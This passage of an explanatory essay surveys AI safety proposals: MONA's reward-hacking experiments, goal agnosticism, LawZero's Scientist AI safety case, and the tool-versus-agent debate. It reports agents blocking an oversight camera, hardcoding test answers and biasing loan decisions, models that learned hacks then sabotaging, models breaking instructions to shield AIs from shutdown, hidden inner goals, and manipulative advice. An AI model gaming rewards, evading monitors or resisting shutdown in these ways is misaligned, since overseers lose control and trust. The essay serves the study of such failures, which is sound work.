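The size of the improvement is weak evidence of how capable MONA agents can become. Gemini was already so good at these problems that the researchers had to tell it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions so that training could improve it. Some of the gain therefore probably came from recovering skill that the prompt had suppressed. The exploit also depended partly on the set-up. In early versions of the task, the starting model attempted it so rarely that ordinary training produced safe behaviour too.

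Another two-step task, run with the same model and five seeds, simulated loan decisions. Ordinary training made the decisions depend on applicants' nationality, which the designers had tried to exclude, but MONA did not.

### Blocking the camera

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, allowed longer plans. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid and can push two boxes into a hole, but the designers want it to push in only one. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. The agent can get both boxes into the hole if it first blocks the camera's view with one of them. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, and every other step subtracts 0.01. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the detour loses at most half a point, which is less than the 1 point the second box earns.

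Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on how promising each situation is for an agent that behaves as intended, sometimes adding random noise to imitate an imperfect overseer. They varied how many steps ahead the training procedure optimised. With accurate approval and a one-step horizon, the agent pushed in a single box, but with longer horizons it learned to block the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, it did well without hacking for at least one horizon.

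Those runs used value iteration, which computes the best action for every situation in a table. The researchers also trained neural networks with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the first version of the paper, ordinary PPO learned to block the camera in two of three trials. A later revision averaged ten trials for each method and found the same contrast. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) recovered the figures from the released data:

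| Training method | Blocked the camera | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with accurate approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Heath reran the value-iteration experiment but took the PPO numbers from the published files, so the PPO numbers only confirm what the original team measured.

MONA changes what training rewards, so it doesn't depend on the agent never discovering the exploit. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by starting MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the habit in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task.

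Another version had four partly transparent boxes, and blocking the camera took one, two or three of them. The more boxes the hack required, the further ahead the agent could optimise without finding it. A developer could in theory use a longer horizon when the shortest hack takes many steps, but outside a toy grid nobody knows how many it takes.

### How capable can such an agent be?

Two results in the paper bear on the upper limit. Suppose the overseer has a way of doing the task, a policy π, and can say exactly how much reward π would go on to collect from any situation. Write that amount as $v_\pi$ and let the approval be

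$$r^{A}(s_i,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[v_\pi(s_{i+1})\right].$$

A MONA agent that maximises its objective perfectly will then do at least as well as π from every starting point. Similarly, if a chess player can ask a master to evaluate the position after each possible move, choosing the move with the best evaluation is never worse than playing the master's own move, and is sometimes better. If π is already the best possible policy, the MONA agent is optimal too, so a one-step horizon does not limit performance when the overseer is good enough.

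But the same result shows that MONA's safety doesn't come from its short horizon. "Optimal" here means optimal for the reward as written. In Camera Dropbox the optimal policy blocks the camera, so an overseer who accurately reported that policy's value would teach a one-step agent to block it. MONA avoided the hack because the approval came from a judge who valued the intended behaviour.

A commenter on the blog post asked how this would work for an agent that uses a computer, and worried that training would produce actions that look good to the overseer but achieve nothing. The reply gave the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu", but would then approve going back and clicking "Book", so the agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. The reply also recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action,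 and making each step much larger than a single click.

The drawback is that the agent will not learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. It would be hard for MONA to produce Move 37, because an expert judging the move in advance would have rated it poorly. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, which in their view did little serious reward hacking. Reward hacking has since drawn far more attention. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites three benchmarks built to measure it in language models.

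### What the short horizon leaves in place

MONA does nothing to prevent single-step reward hacking. In the coding task, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, which takes no preparation in step one. The length penalty made this a poor strategy there, but another reward might not have. Much of the training that makes chatbots agreeable already has a one-step horizon, because a rater or a learned model scores each reply separately. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compared such training with training over whole conversations and found that the model exploited some of the same weaknesses in both, for example by asking several questions at once. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues more generally that weaker optimisation cannot repair an unreliable reward.

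Farquhar and colleagues accept this because they assume that single actions are easier to judge than long plans, and that single-step hacks do less harm. Both assumptions depend on the size of the step, which has to be too small for the agent to do anything unacceptable within it. That could severely restrict a very capable system.

Evidence that learning to cheat can lead to other misbehaviour also counts against the second assumption. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to hack real coding tasks went on to commit sabotage and cooperate with malicious users. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, followed up with openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and, as the title suggests, found some of the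 effect. If small hacks can change a model's general conduct, their immediate harm is a poor measure of their danger.

Removing the incentive for a behaviour doesn't guarantee that a model won't show it. A trained model's goals may differ from its reward, and a character that developers have instilled may pursue long plans that reinforcement learning never encouraged. Such a model could reason about its own situation and choose a single action that commits its later selves to a course. It might also arrive at a hack by accident because each step happens to look good. Longer horizons don't always do better, either. In one small decision problem in the paper, an agent that optimised one step ahead collected 91 points in total, while one that optimised two steps ahead collected −91.

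The most practical danger is that information about real outcomes leaks into the approval. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct it, listed here from roughly the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The agent loses any plan the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The agent loses benefits that the overseer can't foresee |
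| Relies on a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high score without revealing that a hack will produce it |
| Finishes the task themselves and uses the resulting score | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack unawares |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator pays |
| Lets the agent finish the task for real | The method is ordinary reinforcement learning again |

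The main experiments used the second construction. When the researchers instead let a frozen model finish each episode and used its score as the approval, multi-step hacking came back. The agent could no longer set up hacks for itself to complete in later steps, but it learned to set them up for the frozen model.

Applying MONA widely would probably require training a model to give the approval, and Heath made a first attempt at this in Camera Dropbox. The approval was one classifier's estimate of the chance that an action belonged to intended behaviour, minus another's estimate of the chance that it belonged to a hack. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most configurations had a single seed. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity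 to cheat, so we can't tell from this result whether learned approval is safe.

### Borrowed foresight

A MONA agent is not goal agnostic, because its training favours immediate states of the world that bring reward and approval over those that don't, and it acts to reach the favoured states. This also makes it an agent in the ordinary sense. The network Wei Dai imagined, which overwrites the record of its own loss, would be carrying out a single-step reward hack, and MONA would give it no reason to stop. Myopic training may still be useful as part of a larger design. The Corrigibility Transformation, a proposal for making agents accept correction, also relies on it.

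A goal-agnostic predictor can also produce long plans, but its foresight comes from the text it predicts. Farquhar and colleagues note that next-word predictors write coherent paragraphs by imitating patterns created by beings that plan. If a predictor continues a half-written plan for a bridge, each sentence leads towards a finished bridge, without an overseer having to approve it, because an engineer writing the plan would be aiming for one.

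The two sources of foresight therefore fail differently. An agent trained on approval inherits the overseer's blind spots. Approval also rewards it for being persuasive, so training will reinforce a bad plan that looks good to the overseer. A predictor trained on fixed text gains nothing by persuading anyone, but nobody has checked that the text's authors had good purposes. The predictor will reproduce an incompetent engineer's errors, and it will continue a fraudster's scheme as faithfully as an engineer's design, even though an overseer who understood the scheme would have refused to approve its first step.

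Ordinary reinforcement learning learns to plan from the results of actions, so it can find plans that no one has written down and no overseer would have understood, including harmful ones. MONA doesn't train agents on the later results of their actions, but its language-model agents may still have learned to plan by predicting text, since they started as Gemini, which had already been trained on a vast amount of human writing. If such a model already tended to imitate a long plan, one-step training would leave that tendency in place as long as the overseer approved each step.

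## Is a goal-agnostic system an agent?

A goal-agnostic system can be an agent in the decision-theory sense, but it lacks the preferences about the world that make agents dangerous. Decision theorists count anything as a rational agent if it acts as though it were maximising a utility function. An ideal predictor does this, because it assigns each possible next word the probability that gives the best expected score. When a reader asked in the discussion below the *FAQ* whether "goal agnostic agent" is a contradiction in terms, porby replied that it needn't be. An ideal predictor can even be a strong optimiser, but its utility function concerns its own output, which it already controls, so it has nothing to gain by acting on the world.

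Writers on AI safety usually use "agent" more narrowly, to mean a system that prefers some future states of the world and acts to bring them about. A goal-agnostic model isn't an agent in this sense, though a character it simulates may be.

### Why the description isn't trivial

An input-output description fits any behaviour, so porby's test for goal agnosticism is whether a description with unconditional preferences about the world fits too. By this test, porby concludes that porby is not goal agnostic. Someone could write out what porby would do in every situation, but porby would still prefer some states of the world to others.

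A commenter tried to get around this with a thought experiment in which porby is a digital brain whose unpleasant boss restarts it whenever its preferences prevail over the boss's. porby answered that the brain would still have preferences and the boss would merely be overriding them. The brain and the boss taken together would also fail the test, since the pair acts on whatever preferences get past the boss. In another comment, *A model that “wants” to be goal agnostic*, porby points out that a maximiser is still a maximiser when its preferences are satisfied. A system that does nothing because it likes the world as it is would therefore fail too.

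In practice, instrumental behaviour is the sign of a preference. porby contrasts a system that performs Bayesian inference, updating probabilities as evidence arrives, with one that *wants* to perform it. The first updates when it receives evidence, while the second has a reason to do as much inference as possible and in the extreme case would consume the universe to do more. The distinction is clear in theory but hard to observe, because the two could answer ordinary questions identically and might differ only when the second saw a chance to get more of what it wanted.

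### Playing chess and wanting to win

Suppose someone gives a broadly trained predictor the record of a chess game, with a heading that rates White far above any human. The predictor supplies White's moves, and White wins. porby agrees that the simulated player has preferences about the board. The *FAQ* compares this predictor to a machine with unlimited computing power that searches for whatever actions minimise its chance of losing, regardless of anything else.

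Both systems win at chess, but they behave differently elsewhere. The search machine would do anything that made losing less likely, including things unrelated to chess and disastrous for everyone else. The predictor reproduces a chess player, and nothing in its training implies that chess players are so single-minded. The search machine is always an agent, whereas the predictor reproduces one only under certain conditions.

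porby concedes that someone could also condition a strong enough predictor to reproduce the search machine, and the results would then be just as bad. The difference is in what each system does by default.

The line is less clear if someone trains a new model on the first model's chess moves. If the training data also contain many other subjects with ordinary continuations, porby thinks the new model can still be goal agnostic, because chess is just one of the conditions it has learned. If the data constrain nothing outside chess, unconditional preferences have much more room to develop. porby would still not expect a fanatical chess maximiser, since the model has learned to imitate, not to maximise, but watching it play chess could not settle whether it is goal agnostic.

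### Agency as a matter of degree

LawZero treats agency as something a system can have more or less of. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, say it rests on three pillars:

- **Affordances** are the actions available to a system. A weighing scale can only display a number, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
- **Goal-directedness** is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that leads to it.
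- **Intelligence** is the ability to learn, remember and reason efficiently.

A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) has no goal if training only rewards it for reporting accurate probabilities, but it acquires a preference if its designers give one category double weight. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a language model trained on human text has no goals as a predictive model, but that developers can easily give it goals through reinforcement learning or the software around it. This agrees with porby's view of the model and its characters. But their notion of a preference is broader than porby's. The classifier with the double-weighted category favours one of its own answers, which porby's definition allows as long as the classifier has no preference about what happens in the world.

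Bengio has also proposed a way to measure agency. In a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he used the game of Go. If about one move in a hundred is good and a player needs about a hundred good moves to win, then random play wins with probability

$$0.01^{100}=10^{-200}.$$

The logarithm of this number, about 664 bits, is the information needed to pick out a winning strategy. A system that reliably achieves something so unlikely has a high degree of agency. Systems that reach a goal are rarer when the goal is harder to reach by accident, and LawZero's case for safety depends on that rarity.

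### How Scientist AI is meant to work

Scientist AI is a design meant to achieve intelligence while limiting the other two pillars. Its core is an *estimator*, which receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the estimator might assign 5% to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. An ordinary language model, given the same sentence, assigns probabilities to the words that could come next.

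The first step is contextualisation, in which software rewrites the training data so that every record is either a factual observation or a communication act. Measurements, program outputs and proven theorems count as factual observations. Nearly everything else becomes a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the false claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth becomes a true record that Ptolemy wrote it. If someone flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model would learn to repeat them, while the estimator would only learn more about the people who made them.

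Next, developers train the estimator to explain these records. A second component, the *generator*, produces possible explanations in plain language, and the estimator estimates how probable each one is. For every record of someone claiming X, the explanations must include the possibility that X is true. The estimator therefore has to estimate how probable X itself is, even in subjects such as history, where nearly all the data are things people have said. LawZero expects the estimator to favor factual explanations because one fact can account for many separate remarks.

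The estimator is trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior, because nobody can calculate it exactly for the whole world. An exact calculation would give every possible explanation of the data an initial weight, higher for shorter explanations, and then adjust each weight according to how well the explanation fits.

**Consequence invariance** requires that the effects of the estimator's answers never influence which estimator the training produces. LawZero illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. The prediction is accurate only because the player made it come true. The rule excludes ordinary reinforcement learning, as well as the common commercial practice of comparing several versions in use and keeping the one that did best. Like the consequence-blind forecaster described earlier, the estimator may still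 predict what its answers will cause.

Some predictions change their own outcome. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gives the example of an election in which people trust the AI so much that they vote for whichever candidate it predicts will win, so either prediction would be correct. Scientist AI deals with this by estimating how probable the event would be if the system published the answer *q*. If several values of *q* would prove accurate, the surrounding software chooses among them by rules that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues call accurate evaluation of these hypotheticals an open problem.

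When Scientist AI is in use, the generator may propose anything, including misleading arguments, because the estimator checks each step. The software then uses the estimator as a *guardrail*. It estimates the probability of a specified harm if it releases the answer and if it withholds it, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise that probability too much.

### What the safety case proves

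Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a formal argument that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous estimator. (They rename the estimator the "Predictor" and the generator the "Explainer".) They first state consequence invariance as a symmetry. Let σ be any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all the initial probabilities unchanged. An estimator *Q* is consequence-invariant if

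$$Q(y\mid x)=Q(\sigma y\mid \sigma x)$$

for every such σ. It has no favourites among futures that the evidence cannot tell apart.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. In simplified terms, the published forecast sets the probability of a step to the right, within limits of 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is self-fulfilling. An estimator steering the marker to +5 would forecast 75% whenever the marker was to the left of +5. Swapping left and right is one of the permitted relabellings, so an invariant estimator that forecasts 75% at position 3 must forecast 25% at position −3, which pushes the marker away from +5. At zero it must forecast 50%. It therefore cannot steer the marker to +5 from every starting point. The symmetry rules out many goals, but the estimator could still steer the marker to zero, because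 swapping left and right leaves that goal unchanged.

A half-trained network will almost certainly break this symmetry by making lopsided errors, so Bengio and colleagues require it only of the training process. The main theorem then concerns what that process might produce along the way. An estimator counts as dangerous if using it, with the guardrail on, raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with never answering. Bengio and colleagues group estimators into narrow bands with nearly equal training loss and prove that

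$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

*R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous estimators in any band among randomly initialised networks. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. If at most one in a billion estimators in any band were dangerous at initialisation, and training could multiply that share by at most a thousand, the bound would be one in a million. The proof takes a few lines because the theorem assumes that *C*<sub>bad</sub> is finite and does not establish how large either number is. Whether the bound is reassuring depends entirely on the arguments that both are small.

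A second theorem looks at each band separately. In simplified notation, it bounds the dangerous share by

$$\exp\left[K_{\text{train}}+K_{\text{init}}+\log N-d\,\Psi\right].$$

The first term measures how far training might accidentally move towards dangerous estimators, and the second measures how far the random starting point favours them. *N* is the number of distinct patterns of error that could cause the harm. The last term contains *d*, which is roughly the number of questions the estimator can answer and is astronomically large. If Ψ isn't too close to zero, this term far outweighs the others. Bengio and colleagues warn that the term can become very small if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training loss.

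They also give a simpler result for readers who doubt the assumption about *C*<sub>bad</sub>. With enough computation, the estimator approaches the Bayesian posterior, so if the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail, the estimator eventually will be too. The result doesn't cover the imperfect estimators that developers would use in practice.

The wider argument also assumes that nobody chose the data or the initial weights to bring about some outcome, and that the harm requires many coordinated errors rather than a single bad answer. It further assumes that the Bayesian posterior reflects the relevant dangers, because the theorem measures harm by what the evidence supports, not by what is true. Bengio and colleagues describe what contextualisation must achieve but don't provide a finished method.

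The safety case covers only hidden goals in the estimator itself. It excludes honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the estimator and groups of estimators that interact. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the work, says it rests on assumptions and offers no absolute guarantee. A stricter guardrail withholds more answers, so there is a trade-off between safety and usefulness. The announcement says there is none between accuracy and safety, which may be true of the estimator. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection, to be combined with independent verification and operational controls.

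### Two arguments that dangerous agents are rare

porby and Bengio both argue that a dangerous agent is very unlikely to appear by chance, but they have different lotteries in mind. porby imagines drawing a random piece of behaviour from one trained model. Bengio imagines drawing a random estimator from all those that fit the data about equally well.

porby relies on the breadth argument, introduced earlier with the players of chess and antichess, in which varied data make every preference conditional. One weakness is that a condition may be so common that it hardly restricts anything. Training should stop a model from applying the human desire to survive to a table of rainfall. But the model could learn to apply that desire whenever a person or an assistant is speaking, and this covers nearly every conversation people have with chatbots. The model would be goal agnostic by porby's preference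 condition, while the character that users meet would reliably want to survive. Bengio has this kind of inheritance in mind when he tells 80,000 Hours that pretraining gives models a drive for self-preservation. He cites experiments in which models broke instructions to protect other AIs from shutdown, which he finds hard to explain as a way of gaining reward. porby could reply that the drive belongs to the character, but that would be little comfort to someone trying to switch the system off.

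The argument could also fail inside the network, and porby describes the most likely way. The best way to predict many kinds of text might be to use a general-purpose optimiser, with the rest of the network setting its target each time. As training strengthens this optimiser, it could come to understand that it is in training. Its target might then switch to a goal of its own, which it would hide by predicting well, before training could correct the change. porby doubts each step, especially that such a network could take on a second goal without predicting worse.

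The risk also depends on how much internal space the system has between input and output. porby imagines a predictor that contains a whole simulated world, in which a hero spends years on a quest to obtain each set of probabilities. The inhabitants would have plenty of room to develop goals. Current language models have far less space, but porby thinks badly allocated internal space could weaken the argument.

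Bengio's argument has a different difficulty, because rarity makes an outcome unlikely only if nothing in training favours it. In his Go example, winning strategies are astronomically rare, yet Go programs routinely find them because training rewards winning. Accurate estimators are also astronomically rare among random networks, and training must find one. Bengio and colleagues recognise the problem, which is why they need consequence invariance. This removes the direct training signal towards such an outcome, but training for accuracy might still lead to one indirectly, for example because an inner optimiser of the kind porby describes is good at explaining data.

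The sizes of the numbers also depend on treating errors as separate events. Bengio and colleagues imagine the estimator as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm its users. Serious harm might require 100 wrong safety judgements for each of 100 users. If 1% of estimators made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be

$$0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}.$$

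They present this as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors in neural networks often have a common cause. An estimator that failed to classify flattery as dangerous might make all 10,000 mistakes at once. If 1% of estimators had that blind spot, the dangerous share would be about 1%. Bengio and colleagues respond to such worries by saying that training gives weight to safety questions, so a broad blind spot would raise the loss. But a higher loss only moves such estimators into a worse band, and the main theorem needs them to be rare in every band. The second theorem handles this better because it allows each band its own bound.

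Experiments could refute either argument more easily than confirm it. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous estimators among networks with similar losses, and say that finding many would refute the claim that they are rare. Finding none would prove little, because random networks almost never predict well, which makes the accurate networks that matter most the hardest to sample.

### Does either property imply the other?

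Goal agnosticism removes only one of LawZero's three pillars of agency, the goals. A goal-agnostic model might still be very intelligent and have access to email, money and computers. Fornasiere and colleagues think it would have no reason to use these toward any particular end, but that changes once someone asks it to play a character with a goal. A goal-agnostic model can therefore produce an agent on request, even if it isn't one itself.

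Non-agency doesn't imply goal agnosticism either, because a system can be a non-agent simply by lacking the means to act. A highly intelligent machine that wants to rule the world but has no way to affect anything has close to zero agency on LawZero's account, but it still has the kind of standing preference that goal agnosticism forbids. The two properties coincide only when a system is a non-agent because it has no goals.

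Scientist AI is meant to be a non-agent for that reason, so a successful version of its estimator would also be goal agnostic. LawZero wants Scientist AI to explain why people wrote what they did and never to speak as one of them, whereas porby accepts that a language model will imitate people and relies on users to choose whom it imitates.

That separation is weaker than it appears. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good estimator would retain enough information to reproduce an ordinary language model's predictions. Someone could imitate a given writer by asking how likely it is that the writer's next word was "the", repeating the question for other words, and choosing among the answers. Fornasiere and colleagues propose that a public version should refuse questions about what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make a drug. That restriction, rather than the estimator's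 lack of goals, would prevent the imitation.

Neither goal agnosticism nor non-agency makes a system useful. A rock has both properties, because it has no preferences and takes no actions. Scientist AI's consequence invariance doesn't make it useful either. An estimator that answers 50% to every question is perfectly consequence-invariant, so the usefulness has to come from training for accuracy.

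In the FAQ, porby argues that limiting a system's goals need not limit its abilities. Suppose developers train a simulated two-legged figure to travel 100 metres. If they reward it only for arriving, it may flop along the ground or exploit a bug that launches it sideways. If they also reward human-like movement at every step, it has fewer ways to succeed but is more likely to learn to walk. porby thinks word-by-word prediction helps language models in the same way.

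### Objections to Scientist AI

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues, among other objections, that a correct answer may be dangerous. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might describe steps that include building an agent to do it. LawZero would use the guardrail to check the likely effects of releasing such a plan. This works only if the estimator can predict the danger, which the safety case assumes.

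Another objection is that science requires action, so a system that never acts will fall behind systems that explore. Fornasiere and colleagues accept part of this. If two theories fit the data equally well, their estimator averages over both and does not seek evidence to settle which is right. Bengio tells 80,000 Hours that it could still calculate which experiment would be most informative, and a separate system could run the experiment if the guardrail approved. This arrangement may recover much of the lost ability, but the complete system would be an agent.

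The post also argues that no amount of passive data can reveal what causes what. A commenter replied that causes usually come before effects and that people are mostly right when they say one thing caused another. The author answered that a system relying on such clues would only be indexing human knowledge. The post's objection is strongest for data about events in which nobody intervened. Scientist AI would also learn from records of experiments and of what happened when people or machines took particular actions, and these records contain evidence about causes. It could not choose the experiments, so it would depend on others having run the right ones.

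The objection most relevant to agency is that training on human writing will bring human characters back. Contextualisation is meant to prevent this, but it requires the estimator to keep "X is true" separate from "a well-informed person would say X". If the first gradually came to mean the second, users who asked for facts would unknowingly be consulting a character. When an audience member at the 2025 talk asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named this drift in meaning. He has arguments against this happening but could not rule it out. Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether the estimator's answers stay consistent when a statement is rephrased, contradicted or attributed to a speaker. They also admit that a network might hold beliefs it cannot express in words, which these tests would not uncover.

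The guarantees apply only to an estimator trained from scratch. Bengio also wants to adapt existing language models, which would be much cheaper, and hopes to show that this makes them more honest. Those models would start with whatever drives they had learned from human text, so the mathematical argument would not cover them.

Finally, critics say that an honest estimator is too easy to turn into an agent, because anyone can ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then take that action. Bengio agrees that this is possible and plans to do it himself, with the guardrail's questions built into the same network.

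## Is a goal-agnostic system a tool, and does it stay one?

A system is a tool if a person reads its output and decides what to do with it, regardless of the preferences of the model inside it. Goal agnosticism is about those preferences, not about who acts on the output, so a system can have either property without the other.

Suppose a route planner has a hidden preference for sending drivers past a certain shopping centre. It only displays routes, which drivers are free to ignore, so it is a tool. But it is not goal agnostic, because it has a standing preference about where cars go and will slant the routes it suggests toward that preference.

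The opposite case is a goal-agnostic predictor connected to a computer that runs every command the predictor writes. That system is not a tool, because nobody checks the commands. If the input looks like the start of a script that deletes old files, the predictor will continue the script and the computer will delete the files.

### Karnofsky's two claims

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made two claims for tool AI that are easy to confuse. One, about program structure, was that in nearly all existing software, programmers could separate calculating the best action from carrying it out, and so could have the program report that action instead of taking it. IBM's Watson, for example, gave its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have displayed its leading candidate answers with a score for each.

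His other claim was that Google Maps has no motive to trick a driver who prefers a different road. It scores routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one.

The claim about motives is close to goal agnosticism, but the claim about structure does not imply it. Removing the execution step does not change how the program chooses what to display, as the biased route planner shows. Karnofsky knew of such cases, because the Singularity Institute had discussed "Oracle AI", often imagined as a system with its own goals that people confine to answering questions. He said a tool was different because it had no wants that people would need to confine. His proposal therefore needs both a calculation without hidden aims and a person who decides whether to act on the result.

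Karnofsky proposed the tool as an alternative to the institute's plan to build an agent with a carefully designed "Friendly" goal. He put the chance of disaster from such an agent above 90%, even if a hundred highly qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail without feedback along the way. With a tool, people could examine the predicted effects of a goal before giving it to any agent.

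Karnofsky also replied to several objections, including that a tool would have to gather data, which is already a kind of action. He answered that the tool could treat its data as fixed and recommend what else to collect. Once particular steps had proved reliable, people could let the system take them without review. But this is also how a tool turns into an agent, because each review may be unnecessary by the time people drop it, yet after they drop enough of them, nobody is checking what the system does.

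Another objection was that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. Karnofsky thought that anyone so reckless would also ignore a theory of safe goals, so security measures were needed to stop them. That is a reasonable answer to the institute, but it makes the safety of tool AI depend on those measures working.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that a system that only makes suggestions sounds simple in English but is hard to specify as a program. He examined a short program that Karnofsky wrote as an illustration. The program turns the user's request into a scoring function, predicts and scores the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action with the highest score.

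No real program could check every action. Even route planners skip most routes, and some faster methods can return a route slightly worse than the best. On harder problems, the advice would depend heavily on which answers the search could easily reach, as well as on the scoring function. Yudkowsky uses the Rubik's Cube to show how much a good planner might need to do. It took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. To match this, a planner would have to do original computer science and write its own code.

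Reporting the answer is also difficult. A system might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could verify by inspection that the protein would fold as predicted. Designers might then have the system choose the explanation that scores best on some measure of success. Yudkowsky repeats a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. A system scored on the final outcome might tell useful lies, and one scored on the user's happiness might encourage drug use.

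In these cases the system chooses a message *m* for its results. If *U* scores the outcome, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\,U\mid \text{the user reads } m\,],$$

so it can raise the score by changing what the user does. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes evaluating the plan separately from its effect on the listener. The system looks for an action *a* with a high value of

$$\mathbb{E}[\,U\mid \text{someone carries out } a\,]$$

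and then describes it. How persuasive the description is no longer affects the score. The system can also present several options with their costs, benefits and risks, since people's preferences rarely reduce to one number. Drexler warns that competition could undo this, because developers who measure success by demand will favour advice that appeals to people over advice that helps them.

A goal-agnostic predictor does not maximise either expression. Because the model is consequence-blind, it does not choose words for their effect on the reader, though it may simulate a manipulative salesman who does. Goal agnosticism therefore addresses Yudkowsky's worry about manipulation better than tool status does. But it does not help users verify advice whose reasoning they cannot follow. They still have to trust it, and advice can be wrong without any motive to mislead. Yudkowsky admitted that he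 had made little progress in stating precisely what people gain by approving a machine's suggestions.

Karnofsky later changed his mind about whether AI experts had good reasons for not worrying about these risks. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, he explained that he had once assumed they did, and that the distinction between tools and agents had seemed a strong candidate for such a reason. He stopped believing this after getting to know the field. His change of view was about the experts and does not show that the distinction itself is mistaken.

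### Turning a predictor into an agent

People can build an agent around a predictor without changing the model. Suppose an office printer breaks, and the manager has access to a goal-agnostic predictor. The manager types a question addressed to an expert on office equipment, the predictor continues the text with the expert's answer, and the manager reads it and decides what to buy. At this stage the whole system is a tool with no goals of its own. The simulated expert may have a goal, though, because wanting the manager to end up with a good printer is a preference about the world.

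Next, a programmer adds a memory that saves each exchange and adds it to the next prompt, so what the system writes on Monday affects what it writes on Tuesday. The model is still consequence-blind, because its training never rewarded it for leaving itself useful notes. But the simulated expert might leave such notes deliberately, as a human expert would. The system can now carry a plan from one day to the next, so it is no longer reliably myopic.

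The programmer then adds the task of getting the office a working printer for under $300 by Friday. A loop queries the predictor for what the expert would do next, records the output, and repeats until the job is finished. The manager still carries out every step. If we count the instruction as part of the system, the system has a standing preference, like the thermostat set to 72. It then fails porby's preference condition, though it may still meet the sampling condition, since a random sample of its behaviour would probably be about printers.

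Finally, the programmer gives the software a web browser, an email account and a payment card, and lets it carry out whatever the predictor writes. The system is now an agent. If the manager presses stop, the loop can end at once, but a printer the system has already ordered will still arrive.

| Property of the whole system | One question | With memory | With a task | With the ability to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
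| Myopia | yes | not reliably | no | no |
| Goal agnosticism | yes | yes | no | no |
| Non-agency | yes | yes | in part, as it cannot act | no |
| Tool AI | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Corrigibility | trivially, as it stops after answering | trivially | yes, if the loop obeys the manager | depends on the stop control and on what is already under way |

The model remains goal agnostic and consequence-blind throughout. Its parameters never change, and it would give the same probabilities for the same text at every stage. By itself it is neither a tool nor an agent in the narrow sense, and it can neither accept nor resist correction. Its input has changed, and now includes the results of its earlier outputs, such as a supplier's reply to an email. The model itself might change if developers then trained it on which purchases succeeded, since reinforcement learning can give a model preferences that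 training on prediction did not.

In the discussion below the *FAQ*, porby concedes that whatever people build on a goal-agnostic foundation will almost certainly not be goal agnostic. porby expects this and doesn't think people should try to prevent it, because the foundation is meant to be built on.

porby still values the foundation for the advantages described earlier: it is capable without starting out as an adversary, and it can fill the gaps in a request. The manager's instruction does not mention, for instance, that the printer should fit on the desk or that it should not be stolen. The printer example suggests a further advantage. The programmer added the memory, the task and the payment card separately, and could test or remove any of them. The task is also a readable line of text, whereas a goal that training put into a network might be very hard to find.

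The *FAQ* also considers a case in which someone asks for a really good recipe and the system replies with a script that would start a powerful new agent if run. porby treats this as an ordinary failure to specify what the user wanted, and thinks even the GPT-4 of 2023 had enough understanding to rule out such a script as an answer to that request. This defence depends on the system using that understanding, and a person who wanted the script could still ask for it.

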